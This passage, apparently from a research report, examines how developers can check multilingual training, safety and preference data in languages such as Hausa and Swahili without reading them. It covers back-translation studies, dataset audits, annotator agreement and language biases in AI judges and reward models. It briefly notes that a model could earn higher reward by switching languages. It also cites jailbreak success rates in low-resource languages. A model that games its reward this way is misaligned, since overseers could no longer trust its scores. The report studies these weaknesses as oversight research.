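The reviewers who did not speak the language relied on clues that require little or no reading. Anyone who knows a script can usually tell text in it from random characters. A reviewer can spot a bad translation pair when the English sentence and its supposed translation contain different numbers. A reviewer who has looked up one mistranslated word will often find the same mistake elsewhere. Searching the web for a sentence usually leads to the page it came from, where the address or a headline may name the language.

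These methods are fastest on the worst data. Volunteers could get through 100 lines in under two minutes when none of the lines were in the right language. Well-formed text could take two hours, and at that speed a developer may find it cheaper to pay someone who speaks the language. The web search also works only on public text, so a response that a contractor wrote for a private fine-tuning dataset would have no source page to find.

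This test covered the first of the five questions a reviewer might ask about training data, which is whether a line is real text in the right language. It also covered a lenient version of the question about accuracy, because reviewers judged whether a sentence roughly matched an English one. They did not judge whether a statement was true, whether a sentence sounded natural or which of two answers was better, nor did they look for hostile patterns. The conclusion that proficiency is often unnecessary therefore holds for finding junk. Reviewers showed some skill at judging meaning but made many mistakes.

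### Working through machine translation

Machine translation should help most with meaning. The closest controlled experiments use a slightly different task, in which people decide whether a translated message they cannot read is good enough to send.

People who cannot read a translation often check it by back-translation, which means having a program translate it back into their own language and comparing the result with the original. *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2019) describes an early trial with eight Czech speakers who knew almost no German. The participants wrote questions and descriptions of problems in Czech, saw the German translation and its back-translation, and reworded the Czech until they were satisfied. A fluent German speaker then rated the results from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average rating improved from 3.85 for what seemed to be the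 first complete attempt to 2.77 for the final version, but 24% of the translations that participants accepted received the worst rating.

The trial had no comparison group without back-translation, so we can't tell how much back-translation contributed to the improvement. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment that randomly varied which aids people saw. Fifty-two English speakers completed 2,486 short tasks in Czech or Estonian, such as writing a special request on a hotel's website. They saw a back-translation, words that software had flagged as possibly mistranslated, suggested rewordings, or a combination of these.

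Back-translation made people much more confident. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.15 with back-translation alone and 2.84 with flagged words alone. Native speakers rated the resulting messages almost the same, at 4.24 and 4.13, where higher is better. The choice of translation system made more difference. Messages averaged 4.33 with the strongest Czech system and 4.10 with a system trained on much less data to imitate a language with fewer resources.

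A reviewer of training data needs to reject bad text more than to improve it. Two later experiments are closer to that task. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 English sentences from emergency department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with it. For the second decision, one randomly chosen group saw back-translations and the other saw a quality estimate, which is software's prediction of how well a translation preserves the meaning. Bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were adequate and how dangerous the errors were.

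Back-translation was much better than the software's quality estimate for catching dangerous errors. One sentence told a patient how often to take two antibiotics, and its translation was wrong and highly risky. Among physicians who saw a back-translation, 94% rejected the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality estimate. For a sentence saying that surgeons had drained the patient's knee, the rejection rates were 91% and 37%. The software had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as fully consistent with the English.

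But a physician who rejected everything would also catch every dangerous error. Mehandru and colleagues therefore used an overall score that adds points for correct decisions and subtracts points for wrong ones, adding or subtracting more when the physician is more confident. Quality estimates raised this score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6, and physicians who used it did worse on adequate translations than those who saw quality estimates. A back-translation can contain errors from either translation step, so it can make a good translation look bad.

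Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A developer trying to keep dangerous medical advice out of a large dataset might accept losing some good records. That loss would matter more in a language with only a few thousand records.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids for judging translations. They analysed answers from 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish, who judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information. Bilingual annotators had rated half of the translations safe to share and half in need of review, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Participants judged each translation first without an aid and then with one of the four.

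| Aid | Good translations judged correctly | Bad translations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 51% |
| Possible errors highlighted in the Spanish | 75% | 55% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% |
| Questions and answers | 85% | 69% |

The best aid was a table of questions and answers. A language model wrote questions about the English sentence, then answered them once from the English and once from the back-translation. The table used colour to show which answers matched. For a sentence telling a parent to take a baby to hospital today, one question might be "When should the baby go to hospital?" If the answers were "today" and "tomorrow", the participant would see that the translation might have the day wrong. Highlighting helped least, probably because people who don't know Spanish can't tell what is wrong with a highlighted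 Spanish word.

Participants still passed 31% of the bad translations with the question table and 38% with back-translation. Spanish is also an easy case, because it shares many words with English and translation programs handle it well. Mehandru and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to languages that are scarce in the translation program's training data.

Translation errors are harder to catch when reviewing training data than when sending a message. The physicians had the English original and knew what the Chinese was supposed to say. A reviewer who translates a Hausa response into English has nothing to compare it with, unless someone translated the dataset from English and kept the originals. The reviewer can judge whether the English makes sense and whether the advice is sound, but can't tell whether an error came from the translation program or the data.

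### What a translation hides

The invented Hausa record about the baby with a fever shows which faults disappear when a program translates it into fluent English. Below are five possible responses to the baby's mother, each with the English that a good program would probably produce.

| Response | Fault | Likely translation |
|---|---|---|
| *Ki kai shi asibiti yau.* | None | Take him to the hospital today. |
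| *Ka kai shi asibiti yau.* | Addresses the mother as a man | Take him to the hospital today. |
| *Shi yau ka asibiti kai.* | Words in a meaningless order | Take him to the hospital today. |
| *Ka kai shi asibiti gobe.* | Delays urgent care, and addresses her as a man | Take him to the hospital tomorrow. |
| *Kada ka kai shi asibiti yau.* | Forbids urgent care, and addresses her as a man | Do not take him to the hospital today. |

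An English-speaking reviewer would catch the dangerous advice in the last two responses if the program translated *gobe* ("tomorrow") and *kada* correctly. The first three responses look identical in English. If a preference record paired the first response with the scrambled one and marked the scrambled one as better, the reviewer would see the same sentence twice and could not check the label.

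Tone also disappears in translation. *Emmène-le à l'hôpital* and *Emmenez-le à l'hôpital* both mean "take him to the hospital", but a French speaker would use the first with a friend and the second with a stranger. A labeller could reasonably prefer the second in a conversation with an unknown adult, but a reviewer reading in English would see no reason for the preference.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give real examples of grammar mistakes that do not show in an English translation. A Finnish sentence meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand" has *Thaimaaseen* where the correct form is *Thaimaahan*. A Fijian sentence about eating a fish uses *kana*, "to eat", where the grammar requires *kania*, "to eat something".

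Asking a language model to check the original text only partly solves this. Burkert and colleagues had professional linguists write grammar tests in 30 languages, and the best model scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the models' mistakes were accepting bad sentences. The linguists kept only sentences that fooled at least two of five weaker models, so everyday mistakes should be easier to catch.

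These hidden faults partly explain participants' success in the Spanish experiment. Nearly all of its bad translations had changed, omitted or added information, and such errors usually survive back-translation. Five of the ten good translations contained small faults in spelling, word order or choice of synonym. Participants didn't need to notice those faults, because the bilingual annotators had decided that such translations were safe to share. A developer teaching a model to write good Spanish would want to remove those faults.

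### Checking the translation program

Before relying on a program for Hausa, a developer could measure how well it handles the language. Burkert and colleagues do this for 29 languages with round-trip scoring, in which a model translates an English text into another language and back. Language models from three companies then compare the two English versions and score how much of the meaning survived. Nobody has to read the translation, although professional annotators checked the scoring method. Hausa is not among the 29 languages, so a developer would have to run a similar test on it.

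Translation quality was strongly correlated (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a measure of how much text the language has on the web. Translation is least reliable in the languages where developers have the fewest other ways to check their data. The gap between languages has been narrowing with newer models, so failure rates from the older experiments may overstate the problem today.

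A faithful round trip does not guarantee a faithful translation in the middle, an objection that Burkert and colleagues trace back to a critic in 2005. Zouhar and Bojar noticed that the return translation can correct an error and so hide it from the user. For example, a program might write broken Hausa and then recover the right English from it. But Burkert and colleagues also cite a 2010 study that found that round-trip quality correlated with human judgments of one-way quality. Average round-trip scores over many sentences are therefore a reasonable way to compare programs or languages, but a good round trip is weaker evidence about any single sentence.

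Quality estimators don't require translating the text back, but they need their own training data. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025) report in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* that the largest existing collection of human translation ratings has about 1.29 million items but covers only 41 language directions, most of them to or from English. To build a better tool for 13 Indian languages, they collected more than a million new ratings. Each rater had to understand both the original and the translation, and first had to pass a reading test in English or Hindi. Raters like these could also read the training data being overseen, so a developer who has no such raters for a language will also struggle to build a good quality estimator for it.

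## Audits of fine-tuning, preference and safety datasets

A safety dataset usually comes with a description of the languages it covers, who wrote the examples and how often the annotators agreed. A developer who can't read Hausa can still check much of that description. Onuoha and colleagues checked datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French by comparing the creators' claims with their detailed methods and the released files. Their audit can show that a dataset is smaller or more heavily machine-translated than it seems, but not how many of its labels are wrong, because they did not ask native speakers to reread the examples.

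### Twenty-five slices in three languages

The audit covers 25 language slices from 21 resources, with seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. Most contain either social media posts labelled for hate and abuse or prompts that test whether a model will produce harmful output. Two of the French slices pair prompts with responses and are meant for training safety filters. None of the 25 consists of paired responses with a preference label.

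Onuoha and colleagues filled in 31 fields for each slice, such as its size, its licence and how the text was produced. They checked the entries first against the methods section and per-language tables of the original paper, then against the online repository, and then against the released files. When these sources conflicted, they relied on the paper for how the data was produced and on the files for what was available.

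Several first entries in these checks were wrong and had to be corrected. One dataset was listed under Hausa because of a plausible description elsewhere, but its repository showed that it did not cover Hausa. Two datasets that seemed to contain native writing turned out to be machine-translated from English. The repository for NaijaOffens, a set of offensive tweets, describes 17,150 labelled examples in a folder that does not exist. The paper on TukaBench, a set of prompts for attacking models, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the release has 300.

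They then rated the slices for six kinds of gap. These are their overall ratings for each language:

| Kind of gap | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance: translated or synthetic text in place of native writing | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Annotation: low or missing agreement figures | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access: unreleased, restricted or unlicensed data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
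| Harm coverage: types of harm with no native examples | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Reuse: the same texts in several datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality: scores from a single study | Partly below the study's threshold | Above it | Not measured |

Five of the seven Hausa slices contain native writing, but the native examples with usable harm labels cover only hate and abuse. Hausa and Swahili have no native examples about self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no self-harm data at all, even in translation. People often talk about these subjects indirectly, so prompts translated from English could miss the expressions that Hausa speakers use.

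Languages with more digital text don't always have better coverage. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers built a dataset around an election, whereas French has only translated data. French and Swahili each have native examples for four of the six types of harm in the audit, and Hausa has them for two.

Swahili also has less data than the number of datasets suggests. The Swahili portion of AfriHate, a collection of hateful and abusive tweets, consists of relabelled parts of three earlier datasets. Another team merged the same three into a political hate-speech dataset of 101,014 items. A developer who downloaded all five would get many of the same tweets several times, with different labels. Software can find these copies without anyone reading Swahili, but someone who reads Swahili would have to choose between the labels.

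One person rated each slice. The team reviewed the doubtful cases together but did not measure how often two raters would have agreed. Some ratings are open to dispute. The team's rule bases severity for harm coverage on how many types of harm lack native examples. French and Swahili each lack two, but French received "mild" and Swahili "moderate". The sample also favours French to some extent, because the researchers chose French partly as an example of good coverage.

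Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps to attacks on finished models. They cite research from 2026 in which single translated prompts rarely succeeded, but longer conversations in low-resource languages produced harmful responses roughly 42% to 71% of the time. Within the audit's scope, the only multi-turn safety data they found for Hausa and Swahili was synthetic and machine-translated, so they suggest that a lack of such data may explain the remaining weakness. But they also describe the attack success rates as comparable to those in English, which has far more data, so a shortage of Hausa and Swahili data is unlikely to be the main cause.

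### One pipeline in eleven languages

Comparisons between languages are hard to interpret when different teams built the datasets in different ways. Onuoha and colleagues found one case where a single team put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps, and they consider it their strongest evidence that quality is lower for languages with fewer resources.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built *UbuntuGuard*, a benchmark for models that check whether another model's responses follow a set of rules. They started from English questions by experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other models then wrote one conversation that obeyed the policy and one that broke it. The team translated everything with Google Translate, and a language model scored the translations in the test portion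 from 0 to 100.

The Hausa policies averaged 66, below the threshold of 70, while the Swahili policies averaged 93. The conversations averaged 93 in Hausa and 97 in Swahili, so the low Hausa score was specific to the policies.

The scores for the other languages make this weaker evidence about resource level.

| Language | Average policy score | Test pairs before filtering | Test pairs after filtering |
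|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 95 | 345 | 345 |
| Akan | 95 | 313 | 313 |
| Swahili | 93 | 435 | 435 |
| Zulu | 83 | 344 | 318 |
| Xhosa | 70 | 391 | 263 |
| Hausa | 66 | 468 | 278 |
| Luganda | 62 | 166 | 74 |
| Yoruba | 54 | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | 49 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 43 | 388 | 98 |
| Tumbuka | 0 | 261 | 0 |

Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, has much less digital text than Swahili but scored slightly higher. Google Translate may handle Ewe policies well, or the language model that scored the translations may have missed errors because it knows little Ewe. Native speakers checked translations only in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, so the scores alone don't show whether the Ewe translations are good.

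Even in those four languages, the human check consisted of one volunteer per language reading only 20 pairs, each made up of a policy and a conversation. Abdullahi and colleagues used the results to set the threshold of 70 for every language. If a volunteer had found nothing wrong in 20 random pairs, up to about 14% of all the pairs could still have been faulty.

Onuoha and colleagues are only partly right that Abdullahi and colleagues kept and released the Hausa material despite its low score. Abdullahi's team discarded every test pair in which either the policy or the conversation fell below the threshold, which removed 190 of the 468 Hausa pairs. The policies' average score of 66 dates from before this step. To save computing, the team scored only the test portion, so it did not filter the 1,656 Hausa entries in the training portion. If those entries resemble the test pairs, about 40%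 of them would fail the filter.

### What agreement between annotators shows

Only six of the 25 slices come with a figure for agreement between annotators in the slice's language: two in Hausa, three in Swahili and one in French. Onuoha and colleagues write in their introduction that creators disproportionately omit this figure for the lowest-resource language in a collection, but these counts don't show such a pattern. Creators sometimes have a good reason to omit it, because measuring agreement requires several people to label the same posts, which exposes more people to abusive content.

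The highest and lowest of the six figures illustrate how to read kappa. For AfriHate, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of 15 African languages label tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. Kappa was 0.75 in Hausa and 0.55 in Swahili. They used a version called free-marginal kappa, which assumes that someone labelling at random would choose each label equally often. With three labels, the rate of agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is one third. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement:

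pₒ = pₑ + κ(1 − pₑ)

Two randomly chosen annotators of a random tweet would have given it the same label about 83% of the time in Hausa (1/3 + 0.75 × 2/3) and 70% of the time in Swahili.

Other versions of kappa estimate chance agreement from how often the annotators actually used each label, which can give a very different result. Suppose two people check 100 tweets for hate. They both mark the same 2 as hateful and the same 88 as harmless, and each marks a different 5 of the remaining 10 as hateful, so they agree on 90 tweets. Free-marginal kappa is 0.80, because random choices between two labels would agree half the time. But each person marked 93% of the tweets harmless, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 87% of the time. Kappa calculated from that figure is only 0.23. Published kappas are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same version.

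The lower figure for Swahili may reflect a harder task rather than worse annotators. About 19% of the Swahili tweets were labeled "hate", compared with 5% of the Hausa tweets, and the task was harder in Swahili if hate is more difficult to tell from abuse than a neutral tweet is from either. The tweets also came from different sources. Hausa speakers first picked out tweets that seemed likely to be hateful or abusive, a step that Muhammad and colleagues skipped for Swahili. Across all 15 languages, kappa ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. All four languages have far less digital text than French or Spanish, so a shortage of text does not by itself produce low agreement.

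The lowest kappa in the audit, 0.13, comes from the Kenyan part of a dataset on extreme speech. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) describes how its anthropologists carefully recruited annotators, interviewing independent local fact-checkers in four countries, two of them in Kenya, to confirm that they knew the subject and their communities. The annotators sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. If the three labels were equally likely, a kappa of 0.13 would mean that they agreed on about 42% of the passages, compared with 33% by chance. Onuoha and colleagues count this as a Swahili slice, but only about 8% of it is purely in Swahili, so the low figure may have little to do with the language.

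Onuoha and colleagues attribute low agreement to the categories rather than the annotators. If well-chosen local experts can't tell exclusionary from derogatory speech, the distinction may mean little to people in Kenya. This is plausible, but it can't explain the differences within AfriHate, where annotators in all 15 languages used the same categories. A word's meaning can also vary by region. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so two annotators could disagree about a tweet and both be right about how people in their own region would take it.

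A low kappa is a sign of trouble, but the developer needs another person who can read the text to find out which annotator was right. Rare faults can also go unnoticed when kappa is high. If one annotator reversed one label in every thousand, the AfriHate figures would change by only about 0.001.

### Supervising annotators across languages

Many annotation projects have one person in charge of work in several languages. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement in unusual detail in *PRIMEAPE*. Their dataset is for testing automated judges, and they ask developers not to train on it, but its annotators did the same kind of work as people who produce preference data. They chose the better of two responses to a prompt, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice.

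The team consisted of a lead and 15 annotators at Toloka, a data-labelling company. All the annotators had native or near-native command of the languages they worked in. Each completed five practice examples, which the lead checked before letting them start. The lead then reviewed the finished work in English, French and Spanish, while the annotators reviewed one another's work in Hindi, Urdu, Yoruba and Norwegian.

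Annotators could reject a pair of responses if they didn't feel confident about judging it. They used this option very unevenly.

| Language | Reviewer | Pairs offered | Pairs rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Lead | 1,250 | 8 | 0.6% |
| French | Lead | 200 | 97 | 49% |
| Spanish | Lead | 200 | 114 | 57% |
| Norwegian | Other annotators | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| Hindi | Other annotators | 200 | 0 | 0% |
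| Urdu | Other annotators | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Yoruba | Other annotators | 200 | 0 | 0% |

The non-English prompts were translations of the same 20 questions, and mostly the same models wrote the responses, so it would be surprising if half the French pairs were too difficult to judge and none of the Yoruba pairs were. The French and Spanish annotators may have been more cautious, or the lead may have encouraged them to reject doubtful pairs. The lead's review can't be the whole explanation, because English had very few rejections.

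Ties varied just as much. Annotators declared a tie on naturalness for 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French pairs. On truthfulness, ties ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in the text, since models may write uniformly natural French but Hindi of mixed quality. Annotators may also have had different ideas of how large a difference must be to count. Mikhailov and colleagues had only one person label each pair, so they could not measure agreement between annotators, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

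Such differences matter for training because a reward model can't learn from a tie which response to score higher. If a developer collected naturalness preferences this way, 103 French pairs would yield five that favour one response, while 200 Hindi pairs would yield 195. The lead could notice this gap without reading Hindi, but correcting it would require comparing how the Hindi and French annotators judged similar differences. That takes either a person who reads both languages or a shared set of examples with agreed answers.

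For AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues recruited a native speaker to lead each language and control the quality of its labels. They also trained their own annotators, because the usual crowdworking platforms had none for African languages. Someone in charge can therefore read every label, but the people running the whole project still depend on 15 leads, who may not apply the same standard.

Volunteers wrote new examples and edited existing ones for Aya, a large collection of fine-tuning data. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that 2,997 people from 110 countries produced 204,000 prompts and responses in 65 languages. The material they edited included samples of about 100 from each translated dataset in each language. *Aya Dataset* (2024) notes that these edits also indicate how good a dataset is in a particular language. A coordinator can count the edits without reading the language, but a high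 count may only reflect contributors' strong opinions about style.

A third approach is to discard the labels on which people disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes 40,476 preference pairs, about a fifth of them in a multilingual subset covering 13 languages, or an average of roughly 600 pairs per language. It attributes the high reliability of its labels to recruiting annotators strictly, removing those who performed poorly, and dropping outlying labels and pairs with high disagreement. The last step raises agreement automatically. If annotators agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs and 100 of the other 200 are dropped, agreement rises from 80% to 89% without any label improving. The discarded pairs may include careless work, but also cases where speakers have different, equally reasonable preferences.

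Developers of the leading models publish much less about how they supervise this work. In 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. A developer may do more than it reports, but outsiders cannot check.

### Errors in multilingual benchmarks

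Researchers have examined benchmarks more closely than training data, partly because a faulty question can produce a suspicious score. Benchmark error rates don't carry over to training data, but benchmarks are still useful indirect evidence because developers often produce both by translating English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets and found that 56% of the material was translated from English, counting each language in each dataset separately. Only eight of the benchmarks came with information about the annotators' backgrounds.

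Professional translators make serious mistakes too, even in languages with plenty of text. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) looked for errors across the benchmark after noticing that models did surprisingly badly on the French version. One English question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts had become, in German, a question about how many were. The translation lost the negation, the same kind of slip as losing *kada* in the invented Hausa record.

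The researchers found most of the errors without having people read every question. If most of the strong models failed a translated problem, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked whether models could now solve it. This works because each problem has a known numerical answer that is the same in every language, which a preference pair does not have. In one problem, the translation said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models guessed the intended day and solved it anyway, so the method missed the error and the researchers found it by reading.

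Some of the apparent language gap came from the scoring software. It didn't recognise the dot or space that French writers use in place of the comma in "2,000". GPT-5 originally scored 80% in French and 98% in English. Reading the French numbers correctly raised its French score to 90%, and correcting the questions as well raised it to 98%. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from 45% to 86% in Bengali once the software recognised Bengali numerals, with no change to the questions. A developer who saw only the original score would have thought the model was bad at maths in Bengali.

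Machine-translated benchmarks can need even more repair. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists correct translations of 165 tasks for AI agents into Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. The share of tasks the linguists changed ranged from 81% in German to 100% in Hindi. In one Arabic task, the correct answer was "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, but the machine translation had turned it into "lion cub". After the corrections, three leading models scored 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and language.

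Those gains reflect both better translation and the linguists' adaptation of some tasks to local conditions. In one task, for example, they changed an American road trip to a Korean one and replaced miles with kilometres. Kim and colleagues work for a company that sells translation services, but examples like "lion cub" are easy to verify. They also found that awkward language was the most common type of problem but the least likely to coincide with a change in whether a model's answer counted as correct. Mismatches between question and answer were the most likely to do so. They warn that reviewers tend to assume well-written text is accurate. Reviewers of training data who concentrate on fluency may therefore miss the faults that matter most.

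Natively written benchmarks can also be faulty. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes audits of two benchmarks for Indian languages, including MILU, which consists largely of questions from Indian exams. The auditors removed more than 3,500 MILU questions, mostly because part of the question was missing, and repaired about 750 others. Many of these faults, such as a reference to a missing chart, are obvious to anyone who can read the question. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points higher on the corrected version.

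In the other benchmark, IndicIFEval, the auditors flagged natively written items substantially more often than translated ones. The faults were in the software that checks whether a model has followed an instruction, not in the native speakers' writing, so this isn't evidence against the usual advice to prefer native data. In 2,171 cases, the software didn't enforce part of the instruction. In 379 others, it replaced letters from Indian scripts with random Latin ones before counting them. The resulting scores looked normal, so someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

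The same team had native speakers check a random fifth of the benchmark translations that its automated process had accepted, and they judged 26.9% invalid. Across all the translations they reviewed, they judged 95.9% valid in Nepali but only 46.6% in Tamil and 49.2% in Urdu, although Nepali is not the best-resourced of the three. They edited 60.3% of the Nepali translations, so most of those edits can't have corrected serious errors. A coordinator who judged quality by the number of edits, as the Aya project allows, could have badly misjudged the Nepali data.

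### Preference data in low-resource languages

Almost nobody has published a direct audit of preference data in a low-resource language. In such an audit, proficient speakers would relabel a random sample of existing pairs without seeing the original labels, then count how many they would reverse. Onuoha and colleagues checked documentation and files, and their sample contained no preference data. Mikhailov and colleagues collected new preferences in Yoruba but had one person label each pair. The benchmark audits come closest to checking content, but most concern questions with known answers. The share of wrong labels in a typical Hausa preference dataset is therefore unknown, as is whether it is higher than in French or English.

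An audit of this kind need not be expensive. Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators about $25 an hour, and each pair took about 12 minutes, including writing reasons for all five criteria. At that rate, having two people each label 400 pairs would cost about $4,000. If they found 10% of the original labels were wrong, the share in the full dataset would probably be between 7% and 13%. They would also need a third person to settle disagreements, and some pairs would have no right answer.

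For a language with as many speakers as Hausa, access to the data is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Outsiders can't sample preference data that a developer keeps private, though the developer could commission the audit. The audit would provide little evidence about sabotage, because a random sample of 400 preference pairs would probably miss rare hostile examples, as would a sample of 100 lines of web text.

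## Tests of automated judges and reward models across languages

A developer who can't find enough Hausa speakers to relabel preference data could have an automated judge relabel every pair in the dataset. How much to trust the new labels depends on the language, the model, and whether the judge ranks two responses or scores a single response.

### Ranking and scoring

To label a preference pair, a developer only needs to know which response is better. An automated judge can compare the two directly, or a reward model can score each one and the developer can use only which scored higher.

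Filtering uses the score itself. A developer might drop every fine-tuning response that a reward model scores below some threshold, or send low-scoring ones to a human. Suppose the reward model gives a response *y* in language ℓ the score

r(y, ℓ) = q(y) + b(ℓ)

where *q* depends only on the content and *b* is a bonus that every response in that language receives. Say *q* is 2 for the sound answer about the feverish baby and 1 for the dangerous one. If English has no bonus and Hausa has a bonus of 2, the scores are 2 and 1 in English and 4 and 3 in Hausa. The ranking is right in both languages, but a threshold of 1.5 blocks the dangerous answer only in English.

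Ordinary reward-model training doesn't correct a bonus that depends on the language of the response. The loss depends on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so a bonus that raises both equally leaves it unchanged. If the two responses in every training pair are in the same language, nothing in the loss pushes the bonus for Hausa towards the one for English. The bonus also cancels in some later uses. The Apertus team, for example, rated each response against ten others to the same prompt, which removes the bonus if all the responses are in one language. If they aren't, a model could earn a higher reward by switching languages.

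Most tests of judges report pairwise accuracy, which can't detect such a bonus.

### Pairwise accuracy in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) ran the first large multilingual test of reward models in *M-REWARDBENCH*. They took an English benchmark that has a better and a worse response to each prompt, translated it with Google Translate, and had people check the translations and remove bad items. This left 2,869 pairs per language, covering chat, safety and reasoning.

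The tests covered about two dozen models of three types: general language models prompted to act as judges, reward models that output a score, and models trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as scores. Performance fell by an average of 3% from English to other languages for the prompted judges, and by more than 8% for each of the other two types.

GPT-4 Turbo did best, with accuracy between 81.9% in Persian and 85.2% in French, where guessing would score 50%. The accuracy of dedicated reward models varied much more between languages. BTRM-Qwen-2-7B scored 75.5% in Portuguese but 60.5% in Greek and 60.9% in Hindi. The DPO-trained Tülu 2 13B fell to 57.5% in Persian. All of these languages have far more text available than Hausa.

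The labels all come from the English originals. If a translation drops the word that made a response dangerous, the label may become wrong, and the benchmark then counts a sensible verdict as an error. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models scored higher when the translations were better, so translation errors in the benchmark probably explain part of the gap between languages.

Accuracy also depends on how different the two responses are. In a separate task, models chose the better of two translations that people had already rated. For English-to-German translations, GPT-4o chose correctly 95% of the time when the ratings were far apart and 61% when they were close. A judge that scores well on easy pairs could still do badly on pairs with subtle differences in a real preference dataset, even in German.

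### The same answer in different languages

A judge should give the same verdict on the same content in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five judges on questions, maths problems, translations, summaries and dialogue in 25 languages altogether. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with a version of kappa for several raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but the kappas in their main results average 0.24 for verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

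These figures understate how consistent the judges were. Every answer in the test was the reference answer, so "correct" was always the right verdict, and kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions but had a kappa of only 0.14. Those two numbers imply that its verdicts in two randomly chosen languages would have matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries. It accepted 65.6% of them, and by the same calculation its verdicts would have matched only about 79% of the time.

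Even so, the judges were less consistent in languages with less text. On maths answers, the kappa between Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu and in English was 0.002, which is no better than chance. Some of the inconsistency on maths may have been justified, because the problems came from MGSM, where Peter and colleagues found mistranslated questions. If a mistranslation changes the correct answer to a German question, a good judge should reject in German an answer that is correct in English.

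The larger problem for oversight is that the test contained no deliberately wrong answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have been perfectly accurate and consistent. Fu and Liu acknowledge this and explain that equivalent wrong answers across many languages are hard to obtain.

### Higher scores for the same content

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested directly for a language bonus. They had four prompted judges and four reward models score responses in 23 languages, using prompts and responses from the English benchmark and its translations in *M-REWARDBENCH*. They scored only the worse response from each pair, because the better ones tended to bunch near the top of the scale. A high score therefore means leniency towards a bad answer.

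On a scale of 1 to 5, the prompted judges gave average scores of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models' raw scales differ, so the researchers converted the scores to a common scale. Greek scored highest at 0.54 and English lowest at −0.54. The rank correlation between a language's reward-model score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81, so languages with less web text tended to score higher. The relationship was weaker for the prompted judges.

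Indonesian doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored as low as Chinese. Script may also matter, because most of the highest-scoring languages aren't written in the Latin alphabet.

Machine translation is another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues made them with Google Translate. If translation obscured the flaws in a bad response, a higher score would be partly justified. English, the only untranslated language, did have the lowest reward-model average. But French and Spanish also scored low, so translation could explain the pattern only if it obscured flaws much more in Greek and Hebrew than in French and Spanish.

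*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hada and colleagues that compared GPT-4's ratings with people's in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give high scores where people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those written in non-Latin scripts.

### From 23% to 67%

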